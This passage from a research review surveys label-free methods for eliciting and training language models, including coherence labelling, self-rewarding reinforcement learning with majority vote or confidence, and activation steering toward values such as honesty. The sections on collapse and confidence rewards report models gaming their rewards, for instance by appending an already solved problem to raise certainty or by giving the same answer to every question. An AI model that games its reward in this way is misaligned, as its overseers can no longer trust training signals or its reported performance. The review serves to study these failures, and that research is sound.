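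All these datasets also suited unsupervised methods, because their answers were roughly balanced and no feature was more prominent than the truth. Canavan and colleagues found that such methods do worse on less favourable data.

### Why coherent labels might be accurate

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define coherence almost as ICM defines mutual predictability, except that each label depends only on the labels before it:

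χ(D) = Σ log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the earlier examples in D)

If the model's predictions follow the rules of probability, this sum is the log of the probability the model assigns to the whole set of labels. The negative of χ is then the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the model's predictions. The most coherent labels are the ones that take the fewest bits to encode, given what the model has already learned.

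The change in conditioning can matter. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.3 to one way of labelling an entire dataset and 0.01 to another, and a few examples are enough to tell which one is in use. Each label is then easy to predict from the others in both cases, so mutual predictability is close to zero, its maximum. Coherence is −1.7 for the first and −6.6 for the second. ICM could therefore score an unlikely but self-consistent set of labels almost as highly as a likely one. Qiu and colleagues' measure would score the likely set clearly higher, and it takes less compute.

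Qiu and colleagues' main theorem covers learning from some labelled examples and a penalty for labels that take many bits to describe. They prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model used for compression is as close as possible to the process that generated the data. A pretrained language model is usually the closest one available. They caution that a method with the best lower bound may still perform worse than others in practice, and they did not run that comparison.

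The theorem also measures accuracy against the process that generated the data. If the data is text written by people, the theory gives no reason to expect ICM to correct mistakes they make consistently.

Qiu and colleagues tested a simple version of coherence optimisation on GSM8K, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote full answers. The method repeatedly resampled answers given the others. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on the questions it resampled, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate test questions. In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern that was coherent but often wrong. Drawing half of each new batch using only the original prompt made this less common. A similar collapse could explain why ICM's labels got worse on Alpaca as the search continued, though nobody has established that.

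### Moral judgements

ICM suits moral questions because people often disagree about the labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied it to four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample of 2,024 everyday judgements from the Commonsense Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. They were more accurate than the corresponding chat models' answers, with or without examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

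On the ETHICS benchmark, ICM raised Llama 8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. Llama 70B scored higher on the utilitarian questions, but ICM still improved it only from 76% to 82%. Like the sun experiment, these results suggest that ICM helps most where the base model already has a clear concept that matches the labels.

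The golden labels in these datasets record what annotators thought, and the ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. High accuracy therefore shows that ICM can recover a widely shared view from the base model, but not that the view is correct or that other societies share it.

The most striking result came from a test of social bias, but it is hard to interpret. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities to produce statements such as "women have the right to equal pay", and counted how often a model failed to affirm them. The error rate averaged 11.97% for base models, 9.85% for chat models and 4.1% for ICM. But the expected answer is always "True", so a method that labelled every statement "True" would score perfectly, and ICM drifts towards giving everything the same label when no rule prevents it. The base and chat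 models also had no examples in their prompts. Adding statements that deny a right would show whether ICM reduced bias or just made the model more likely to answer "True".

A longer version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* adds an experiment with reward models. The experiment trained a Mistral reward model on 4,000 examples labelled by ICM, used it to label the rest, and then trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model was 71.3–75.4% accurate on new moral judgements, close to the accuracy of a version trained on human labels.

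### The values of different groups

When groups disagree, no single set of labels can be right for all of them. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) therefore used ICM to predict how a particular group would answer. For each group, a base model labelled survey questions or pairs of responses. A chat model then used these labelled examples to predict the group's answers to other questions.

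| Benchmark | Groups | ICM labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the US | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Four preferred styles of conversation | 78.7% | 79.2% |

The table gives results for Llama 70B. ICM also scored close to golden labels on a fourth benchmark, where the model wrote open-ended answers to political questions.

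Mahbub and colleagues repeated the test of coherence against accuracy. They altered ICM's labels at random, making them less coherent but keeping their overall accuracy the same. The altered labels did about eight percentage points worse on both surveys, and on GlobalOpinionQA they were no more useful than having no examples. This result, from a different team using different tasks, is good evidence that the pattern among the labels matters.

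The averages hide differences between groups and models. Jordan and Turkey benefited a lot from ICM, while Nigeria, Russia and US Independents did not significantly, and accuracy for Brazil fell. On GlobalOpinionQA, smaller models achieved only about half to two-thirds of the improvement that golden labels gave. The smallest, OLMo-3-7B, got worse with ICM on three of the four benchmarks. Mahbub and colleagues note that ICM relies on patterns in text, which may represent a population badly if few of its members write online.

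A few human labels sometimes improved accuracy substantially. For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues found the questions where ICM was least certain, supplied the country's real answers to four of them, and ran the search again with those answers fixed. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 percentage points to 70%, but reached only 42% when they chose the four questions at random. The large gain suggests that the search had settled on a coherent but wrong set of answers for Nigeria, and that fixing a few of them was enough to lead it to a better set. They ran this comparison with a single random seed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

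## Reinforcement learning from a model's own agreement or confidence

ICM produces its labels before they are used to fine-tune a model or train a reward model. A model can also generate its own feedback during training. The standard way to improve models at maths and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those whose final answer matches an answer key, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Unsupervised methods can replace the answer key by rewarding solutions that reach the same answer as most of the others, or by rewarding the model for being confident in what it writes.

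### Rewarding agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), treat the model's most common answer as if it came from an answer key. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Sample 64 solutions and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most common answer as the label.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 otherwise.
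4. Update the model on 32 of the solutions, and use the updated model to produce the next samples.

"Test-time" means the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing their answers. People still supply the rule for extracting a final answer, so the method doesn't suit essays or open-ended advice, which have no single answer to extract.

The update usually relies on an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each reward with the others for the same question:

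advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows three invented sets of eight answers to "What is 22+59?", where the right answer is 81.

| Eight sampled answers | Rewarded answer | Advantage of "81" | Advantage of "71" | Rewards that match the answer key |
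|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 five times, 71 twice, 82 once | 81 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| 71 four times, 81 twice, 82 and 91 once each | 71 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 2 of 8 |
| 71 twice, 81 once, five other answers once each | 71 | −0.58 | +1.73 | 5 of 8 |

The method gives the same rewards as an answer key when the most common answer is right. If that answer is wrong, as when four of the eight samples agree on 71, training reinforces the mistake and makes the right answer less likely.

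In the last row, most rewards are right even though the label is wrong, because the scattered wrong answers don't match the label either and so correctly get no reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were right. They give this as a reason why the method works on hard questions, but it seems a weak one, because whenever the majority is wrong, every solution with a positive advantage is wrong too.

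### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j at position i. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a 60/40 prediction scores 0.02 and a 90/10 prediction scores 0.51. Their method, Intuitor, uses this score as the reward in GRPO. For the eight answers above, it would favour 81 only if the model was more certain while writing the solutions that led to 81. It doesn't need to extract a final answer, so it can apply to more kinds of text than voting.

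### Gains on benchmarks

| Reward | Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Agreement | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Agreement | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Agreement | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Confidence | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4% | 61.2% |
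| Confidence | Qwen2.5-3B | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% |

The agreement results come from training on the test questions themselves, while Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 separate maths problems. When trained with an answer key, Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.6% on MATH-500, slightly better than with the confidence reward, but only 8.5% on LiveCodeBench.

Some of these gains probably have little to do with reasoning. Training with the confidence reward raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on school maths problems from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, the model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the improvement may come from learning to respond in a usable form.

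### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the accuracy of the reward matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with each of five rewards and measured the change in its MATH-500 score.

| What earns a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority of 64 samples taken before training | 27.1 |
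| Matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 |

The majority vote beat the coin flip by less than six points, so most of its gain on this model does not require information about which answers are right. The coin flip rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. Shao and colleagues found that test-time reinforcement learning consistently improved Qwen models but often did not improve models from other families. Zuo and colleagues, however, reported gains on Llama and Mistral models, so the training settings may also matter.

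Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised how often it wrote code from 65% to about 90% or more.

It is less clear how a random reward could favour any behaviour. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08, while a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Random updates may therefore favour tokens that were already likely.

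Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, summarises the evidence from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation, finding that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

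Later work shows that random rewards can also improve models outside the Qwen family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), coin-flip rewards raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint's maths accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training prompts contained only an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Any claim that rewarding agreement or confidence improves a model therefore needs a comparison with random rewards on that model. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison and found that, in their set-up, random rewards led to collapse while self-certainty gave steady gains.

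### Collapse into a single answer

A model can earn the full reward for agreement by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems, using the majority vote among the model's own answers in place of an answer key. At first, accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did in training with an answer key. It peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer each time.

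*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's samples agreed on 0.

Confidence rewards can fail too. When Zhao and colleagues measured certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the model being trained learned to append an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its certainty score while its accuracy collapsed. Measuring certainty with the current version of the model prevented this in their runs.

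He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tuned five agreement and confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined more slowly, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

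Wrong majorities seem to be a major cause of collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) kept training stable by using an answer key to leave out the wrong labels. But wrong majorities don't always cause collapse. He et al. trained on 32 problems where almost all the initial majorities were wrong, and accuracy on other maths tests still improved. The number of problems mattered more in their experiments. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more.

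Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a mathematical model in which all the problems share a parameter, such as a general bias towards one answer. Training strengthens each problem's own preferred answer and also changes the shared bias. With N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training, so its own answer takes longer to become fixed. The shared bias draws on every problem and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. It takes over when N exceeds roughly

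N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is how strongly the bias affects each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. This supports the mechanism, but the theory's forecasts for individual runs were right no more often than a rule of always predicting collapse.

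### Sharpening and questions beyond the model's reach

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards "sharpen" a model, concentrating probability on the answers it already favours. For majority voting, let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If each update fully maximised the reward, the new probability would be

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

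Suppose β is 1, and the model answers 71 half the time and 81 a quarter of the time, as in the second set of samples above. After three such updates, 71 has a probability of 95% and 81 about 2%. Real updates are smaller, but they move in the same direction as long as the majority stays the same. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, its top answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them.

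Taking more samples does not always make the majority answer more reliable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes chance variation between samples from a majority that would be wrong however many samples were taken. If there are two possible answers and each sample is right 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 73% of the time with nine samples and 95% with 65. The paper concludes that the second kind of error generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, because a wrong majority can look just as decisive as a right one.

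Votes are also least reliable on the problems where the model has the most left to learn. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) examines 9,218 problems on which at most six of Qwen3-4B's eight samples agreed. On 28% of them, no answer reached half the votes. On the rest, the most common answer was right 69% of the time, compared with 87% for the same calculation over all 29,434 problems.

A model can still improve on its initial majority answers through sharpening. On AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, Zuo and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model finished with an average accuracy more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote. Training on one problem can also help with another. When He and colleagues trained on six problems separately, reinforcing mostly wrong answers, the model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. These results suggest that the training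 can bring out general skills the model already has, but they give little reason to expect it to correct a mistake the model makes consistently across a whole subject.

### Delaying collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay collapse. One was to stop training early, using a small labelled set to find when performance peaked. Another was to take majority labels from the original model and keep them fixed. This worked even though Zhao and colleagues' frozen confidence scorer failed, perhaps because a fixed label rewards one answer, whereas a scorer can give high scores to text unlike anything it was meant to judge. The last was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could select without labels by how strongly the samples agreed.

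Other methods change how the votes count. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version. This kept the votes accurate on three Qwen models for which ordinary voting became less accurate. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded measure of consensus. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE produced an average gain of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for ordinary voting. It also reached ordinary voting's final accuracy in less than half the steps.

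He et al. suggest choosing models for ordinary RLVR by how long they take to collapse under majority voting. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from training with an answer key. They say this test needs no labels, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate, and measuring that requires an answer key.

For training at larger scale, they recommend rewards from outside the model, such as running code or checking a formal proof. These can stay reliable as the model improves, but only for tasks where someone can specify the check.

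### Distilling the consensus

A majority vote reduces each solution to a single number. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, use the text of a solution as well. Their method, CANON, has four steps:

1. Sample 32 solutions to a question and find the most common answer.
2. Among the solutions that reach it, choose the one the model was most confident in.
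3. Show that solution to a frozen copy of the model, the "teacher", and record the teacher's next-token probabilities at every point in all 32 solutions.
4. Train the model to match those probabilities without seeing the chosen solution.

The table gives average accuracy on AMC for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 after training on the same problems.

| Training | Answer key | GPU-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
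| None | – | 0 | 66.0% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | No | 8.1 | 70.3% |
| CANON | No | 1.2 | 76.5% |
| CANON with solutions known to be correct | Yes | 1.2 | 76.9% |
| GRPO with correct rewards, 180 steps | Yes | 19.2 | 79.6% |

CANON improved results in 34 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark, covering seven models from four families. Gkountouras and colleagues also ran controls, which the coin-flip results show are needed. Giving the teacher a meaningless placeholder left accuracy at 66.6%, and giving it a solution to a different problem raised accuracy only to 69.9%. Most of the gain therefore depends on the reasoning in the chosen solution.

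The CANON paper argues that its method does more than sharpen, or make a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. On AIME 2025, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 46.7% to 63.3%. That is five more problems out of 30, and failing 32 times doesn't mean that a model can't solve a problem. With a 2% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all 32 about half the time.

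CANON still depends on the quality of the consensus. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 results for individual questions from three models. Accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common answer was right but had less than half the votes, and fell by 3.0 points where a wrong answer had at least half. Only 41 results were of the second kind, though harder questions could produce more. A second round of CANON added at most a point, and a third made the model worse. When the teacher changed along with the model instead of staying frozen, training collapsed within a few steps.

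## Steering towards a named value without preference labels

Rewards for agreement or confidence strengthen the answers a model already favours. Steering instead lets people choose the quality they want. For example, they can specify honesty by contrasting "honest" and "dishonest" prompts, without anyone judging which of the model's answers are honest.

### From two prompts to a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a simple version called activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. To make a model more affectionate, it works as follows:

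1. Run "Love" and "Hate" through the model separately, padding the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. At a chosen layer, subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations.
3. Multiply the difference by a strength, usually less than 15.
4. Run the user's prompt, add the result to its activations at the same layer, and let the model continue.

The unsteered model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued it with a declaration of love. In another test, a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt led GPT-2-XL to write about weddings more than 90% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. People supply the words and tune the layer and steering strength.

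Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied the idea to honesty, using many pairs of prompts. They told a model to be honest or dishonest before the same statement and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's. They then reversed the sign of every second difference and took the first principal component. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average, which would remove what the differences have in common if their signs were not reversed this way.

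Adding the resulting vector made a model answer honestly even when the prompt told it to lie. Another model correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but placed it in the United States after the vector was subtracted. On TruthfulQA, a fixed vector raised the accuracy of Llama-2-13B-Chat from 35.9% to 42.4%. Computing a new difference for each question raised it to 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation. Telling the model to be truthful did not help.

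Other steering methods need labelled answers. Contrastive activation addition takes a question with two possible answers and appends each answer in turn. It then subtracts the activations for the answer that doesn't show the desired behaviour from the activations for the answer that does. For honesty, the question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as the honest answer. Contrast-consistent search uses similar pairs, but contrastive activation addition also requires someone to know which answer shows the desired behaviour, so it can't use questions that nobody can answer. The prompt "You are honest" can go in front of any question, including those.

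### How AntiPaSTO learns to steer

Clark argues that subtraction finds directions that separate two prompts, but that moving along them may not change what the model does. AntiPaSTO (Anti-Parallel Subspace Training for Ordered steering) keeps the two-word contrast and uses gradient descent to learn an intervention that does change behaviour.

The training prompts stop before the model answers. After "You are honest" and "What is the capital of France?", a model would continue with "Paris", and after "You are dishonest" and the same question, it might continue with "Berlin". Clark reasons that the activations at the last token must already reflect which answer is coming. Stopping there also avoids tying the method to one phrasing of the answer. Clark acknowledges that some of the relevant information may be at earlier tokens, which AntiPaSTO does not steer but the model can still use later.

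AntiPaSTO does not add a fixed vector. It makes a reversible change to some of the model's weight matrices, controlled by a setting α. A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into components, each of which links an input pattern to an output pattern with a certain strength. AntiPaSTO learns to rotate the input patterns and adjust the strengths:

W(α) = U(S + αΔS)R(α)Vᵀ + W_rest

Here V holds the input patterns, S holds their strengths, and U holds the output patterns. W_rest is the part of the matrix that is not modified, R is the learned rotation, and ΔS is the learned change in strength. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and α = −1 reverses the rotation used at α = +1.

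The training objective starts from d, the "honest" activations minus the "dishonest" ones in the unchanged model. Let δ₊ and δ₋ be the changes in that difference when α is +1 and −1. Training tries to make the following quantity as negative as possible:

a = cos(δ₊, d) · cos(δ₋, d) · c

The factor c lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks if the changes fall outside a small set of relevant directions. If the cosines are 0.8 and −0.7, their product is −0.56, which the objective rewards. If both settings push the same way along d, the product is positive, and if they push perpendicular to d, it is zero. Training therefore favours an intervention that widens the gap between the two prompts at one setting and narrows it at the other.

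A model could satisfy this objective while producing nonsense, so Clark adds two limits, which affect training only when the model exceeds them. The coherence limit allows at most 0.3√(H + 0.1) of the probability to move between possible next tokens, where H is the entropy (uncertainty) of the unsteered prediction. That is at most about 9% when the model is certain and 31% when H is 1. The ordering limit requires the model's preference for the honest text over the dishonest one to rise at one setting and fall at the other.

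The objective doesn't determine whether +1 or −1 means "honest", and the outcome varies with the random seed. After training, Clark uses a small validation set to identify which sign it is, so the method needs a little human input beyond the two words.

### The test on moral dilemmas

Clark trained on 800 pairs of simple prompts and tested on 1,360 unseen moral dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas dataset. In one, a project manager notices a colleague using company resources for a personal project and must decide whether to report it. Each action in the dataset is labelled with the values that favour it, and here honesty favours reporting. Clark added 40 control questions, on things like arithmetic and favourite colours, whose answers should stay the same.

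The main measure is Steering F1, which counts "flips", or answers that change between yes and no:

net = max(0, flips in the right direction − flips in the wrong direction)

precision = net / (net + flips on control questions)

recall = net / number of questions about the target value

Steering F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a method is tested on 100 honesty questions and 100 control questions, and produces 30 right flips, 10 wrong flips and 20 control flips. It has a net of 20, a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.2, which gives a score of 28.6 out of 100. If the wrong flips outnumber the right ones, the score is zero. Clark's full version also gives more weight to flips on answers the model was confident about, and applies a further penalty based on output probabilities.

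The table shows the honesty results for Gemma-3-1B, a model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote the engineered prompts. The simple prompts were plain instructions to be honest or dishonest.

| Method | Steering F1 | Honesty answers that flipped | Flips in the wrong direction | Control answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Engineered prompt | 13.0 | – | – | – |
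| Simple prompt | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Activation addition | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AntiPaSTO scored about seven times as high as the simple prompt and changed three times as many honesty answers, almost always in the intended direction. But it also changed nearly half the control answers, so its effect was not limited to honesty. Activation addition changed no answers; its vector may have been too weak rather than pointed the wrong way. On Qwen3-4B, activation addition scored 6.1, compared with 9.3 for AntiPaSTO and 2.6 for the simple prompt.

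Clark also reports preliminary evidence that steering works where a model resists prompting. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, telling the model to be honest and telling it to be dishonest both lowered its honesty score, from 0.3 to −0.4. AntiPaSTO moved the score in both directions, from −0.2 at the dishonest setting to 0.6 at the honest one. However, the same change also raised the score on arbitrary preferences from 1.4 to 3.0 and on maths from −0.3 to 0.7. Both shifts are larger than the honesty shift, so much of the effect may be a general change in how the model answers.

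The dilemmas also measure only whether a model recommends the honest action in an imagined situation, often when honesty conflicts with values such as self-interest or loyalty. A model that becomes more likely to recommend reporting a colleague does not necessarily become more likely to reveal what it knows, which is what eliciting latent knowledge requires.

### Other values, random seeds and larger models

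Clark repeated the experiment for five other values, training with three random seeds for each. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Value | AntiPaSTO | Engineered prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 31.2 ± 5.3 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| Ambition | 8.9 ± 5.3 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Courage | 7.3 ± 9.5 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Friendliness | 12.8 ± 15.1 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Responsibility | 14.4 ± 3.0 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
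| Tradition | 8.3 ± 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

AntiPaSTO has the higher average on five of the six values, but honesty is the only value where its lead is much larger than the variation between seeds. For friendliness, the standard deviation is larger than the average.

Even the honesty score is not very stable. When Clark tested the method's components in a separate set of runs on the same model, the complete version averaged 21.4. Those runs also suggest that the method's success depends on design details. The score fell to 5.2 without the coherence limit, and to 1.0 when Clark replaced the rotations with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small learned update to each weight matrix. Removing the ordering limit lowered the score only to 17.5.

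With default settings, AntiPaSTO beat simple prompts on all five Gemma and Qwen models with up to four billion parameters, although it scored only 5.5 and 9.3 on the two largest of these. Larger models needed different settings, and most random starting points failed. The best run on Gemma-3-12B scored 43.9, against 17.2 for simple prompting. The best on Qwen3-14B scored 25.7, while Clark gives the prompting score as 0.0 in one table and 8.3 in another. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored 19.9 and AntiPaSTO 9.4. The method can therefore work on larger models, but someone without a labelled test set would not know which run to keep.

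### Effects that reverse between inputs

A steering vector can have the opposite of its intended effect on many inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive activation addition on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets, each covering a different behaviour. For about a third of the test questions, steering made the answer that showed the behaviour less likely relative to the alternative. The proportion ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. These figures are not comparable with AntiPaSTO's 1.9% of wrong flips, because a shift in the wrong direction may not change the answer.

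These vectors came from labelled answers, but the problem does not seem to be specific to labels. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, some of which left out the answer and used instructions to encourage or discourage the behaviour. All seven worked on average, but none was clearly best and all produced many reversals. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

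The behaviour itself seems to matter more. A steering vector is an average of many differences, and it represents them well only if they point in roughly the same direction. If half the differences were (1, 3) and half (1, −3), their average would be (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with either. Braun and colleagues found that steering was stronger and reversed less often when the individual differences pointed in a similar direction to their average. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector. In a thesis on the same experiments, Braun suggests using such measurements as a diagnostic, since researchers can make them before steering. Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction represents poorly.

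Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) earlier found similar reversals in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, and warned that a vector may capture quirks of the prompt template instead of the intended concept. That risk also applies to pairs built from "You are honest" and "You are dishonest". Clark cites Braun and colleagues as a reason to learn the intervention by gradient descent, but the variation between seeds suggests that this approach has its own reliability problem.

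### Prompting as a baseline

Asking a model for something is usually the easiest way to get it, so a steering method should at least match a good prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting on two Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

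| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detecting the concept (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe trained with labels | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting also improved more with model size. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the two-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the nine-billion-parameter one, while the score for steering with the difference between averages stayed at about 0.24. Stronger steering made all the models follow instructions less well.

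These results are weaker evidence against contrast-based steering than they appear. Wu and colleagues built their vectors from unpaired texts that did or did not contain a concept, so the texts differed in many other ways. Most of their concepts were also narrow topics that are easy to request in words, unlike a value the model may resist adopting. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the results for sparse autoencoders, showing that the features came close to the LoRA score once a supervised procedure had selected and labelled them. That procedure needs more human input, and LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

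Clark compares against prompts engineered with the AxBench procedure, so the honesty result on Gemma-3-1B is more impressive than if it had only beaten "You are honest". But a one-billion-parameter model is poor at following instructions, so prompting may work better on current models. The loss to simple prompting on Llama-3.1-8B also suggests this.

### Side effects on other behaviour

Steering can also change behaviour that nobody meant to affect. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) applied five steering methods to three models to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or stop the models from refusing harmful requests, then measured changes across 18 datasets.

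Social behaviour, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, was the most vulnerable, worsening by up to 76%. Removing refusals reduced performance on commonsense moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning ability changed by less than 2% on average, so testing only reasoning would have missed most of these changes.

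Siu and colleagues excluded steering settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Dropping this filter made steering more effective but often more than doubled the side effects. They also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases. This usually gave a better balance between effectiveness and side effects, but Llama-3.1-8B still became more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests when steered against one kind of hallucination.

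AntiPaSTO was not among the five methods, and most of those used labelled examples, so the exact figures do not apply to it. But leaving out preference labels does not obviously prevent side effects, because the model's contrast between "honest" and "dishonest" may include not only honesty but also tone, caution and political associations. Clark's 40 control questions cover little of this range, and AntiPaSTO changed the answers to many of them.

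### What causal evidence adds to probing

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment. Probing tests for correlation, while steering is a form of manipulation:

| Test | What researchers do | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predict the property from activations along the direction | The activations carry the information |
| Manipulation | Strengthen or weaken the activations along the direction | Changing them affects behaviour |
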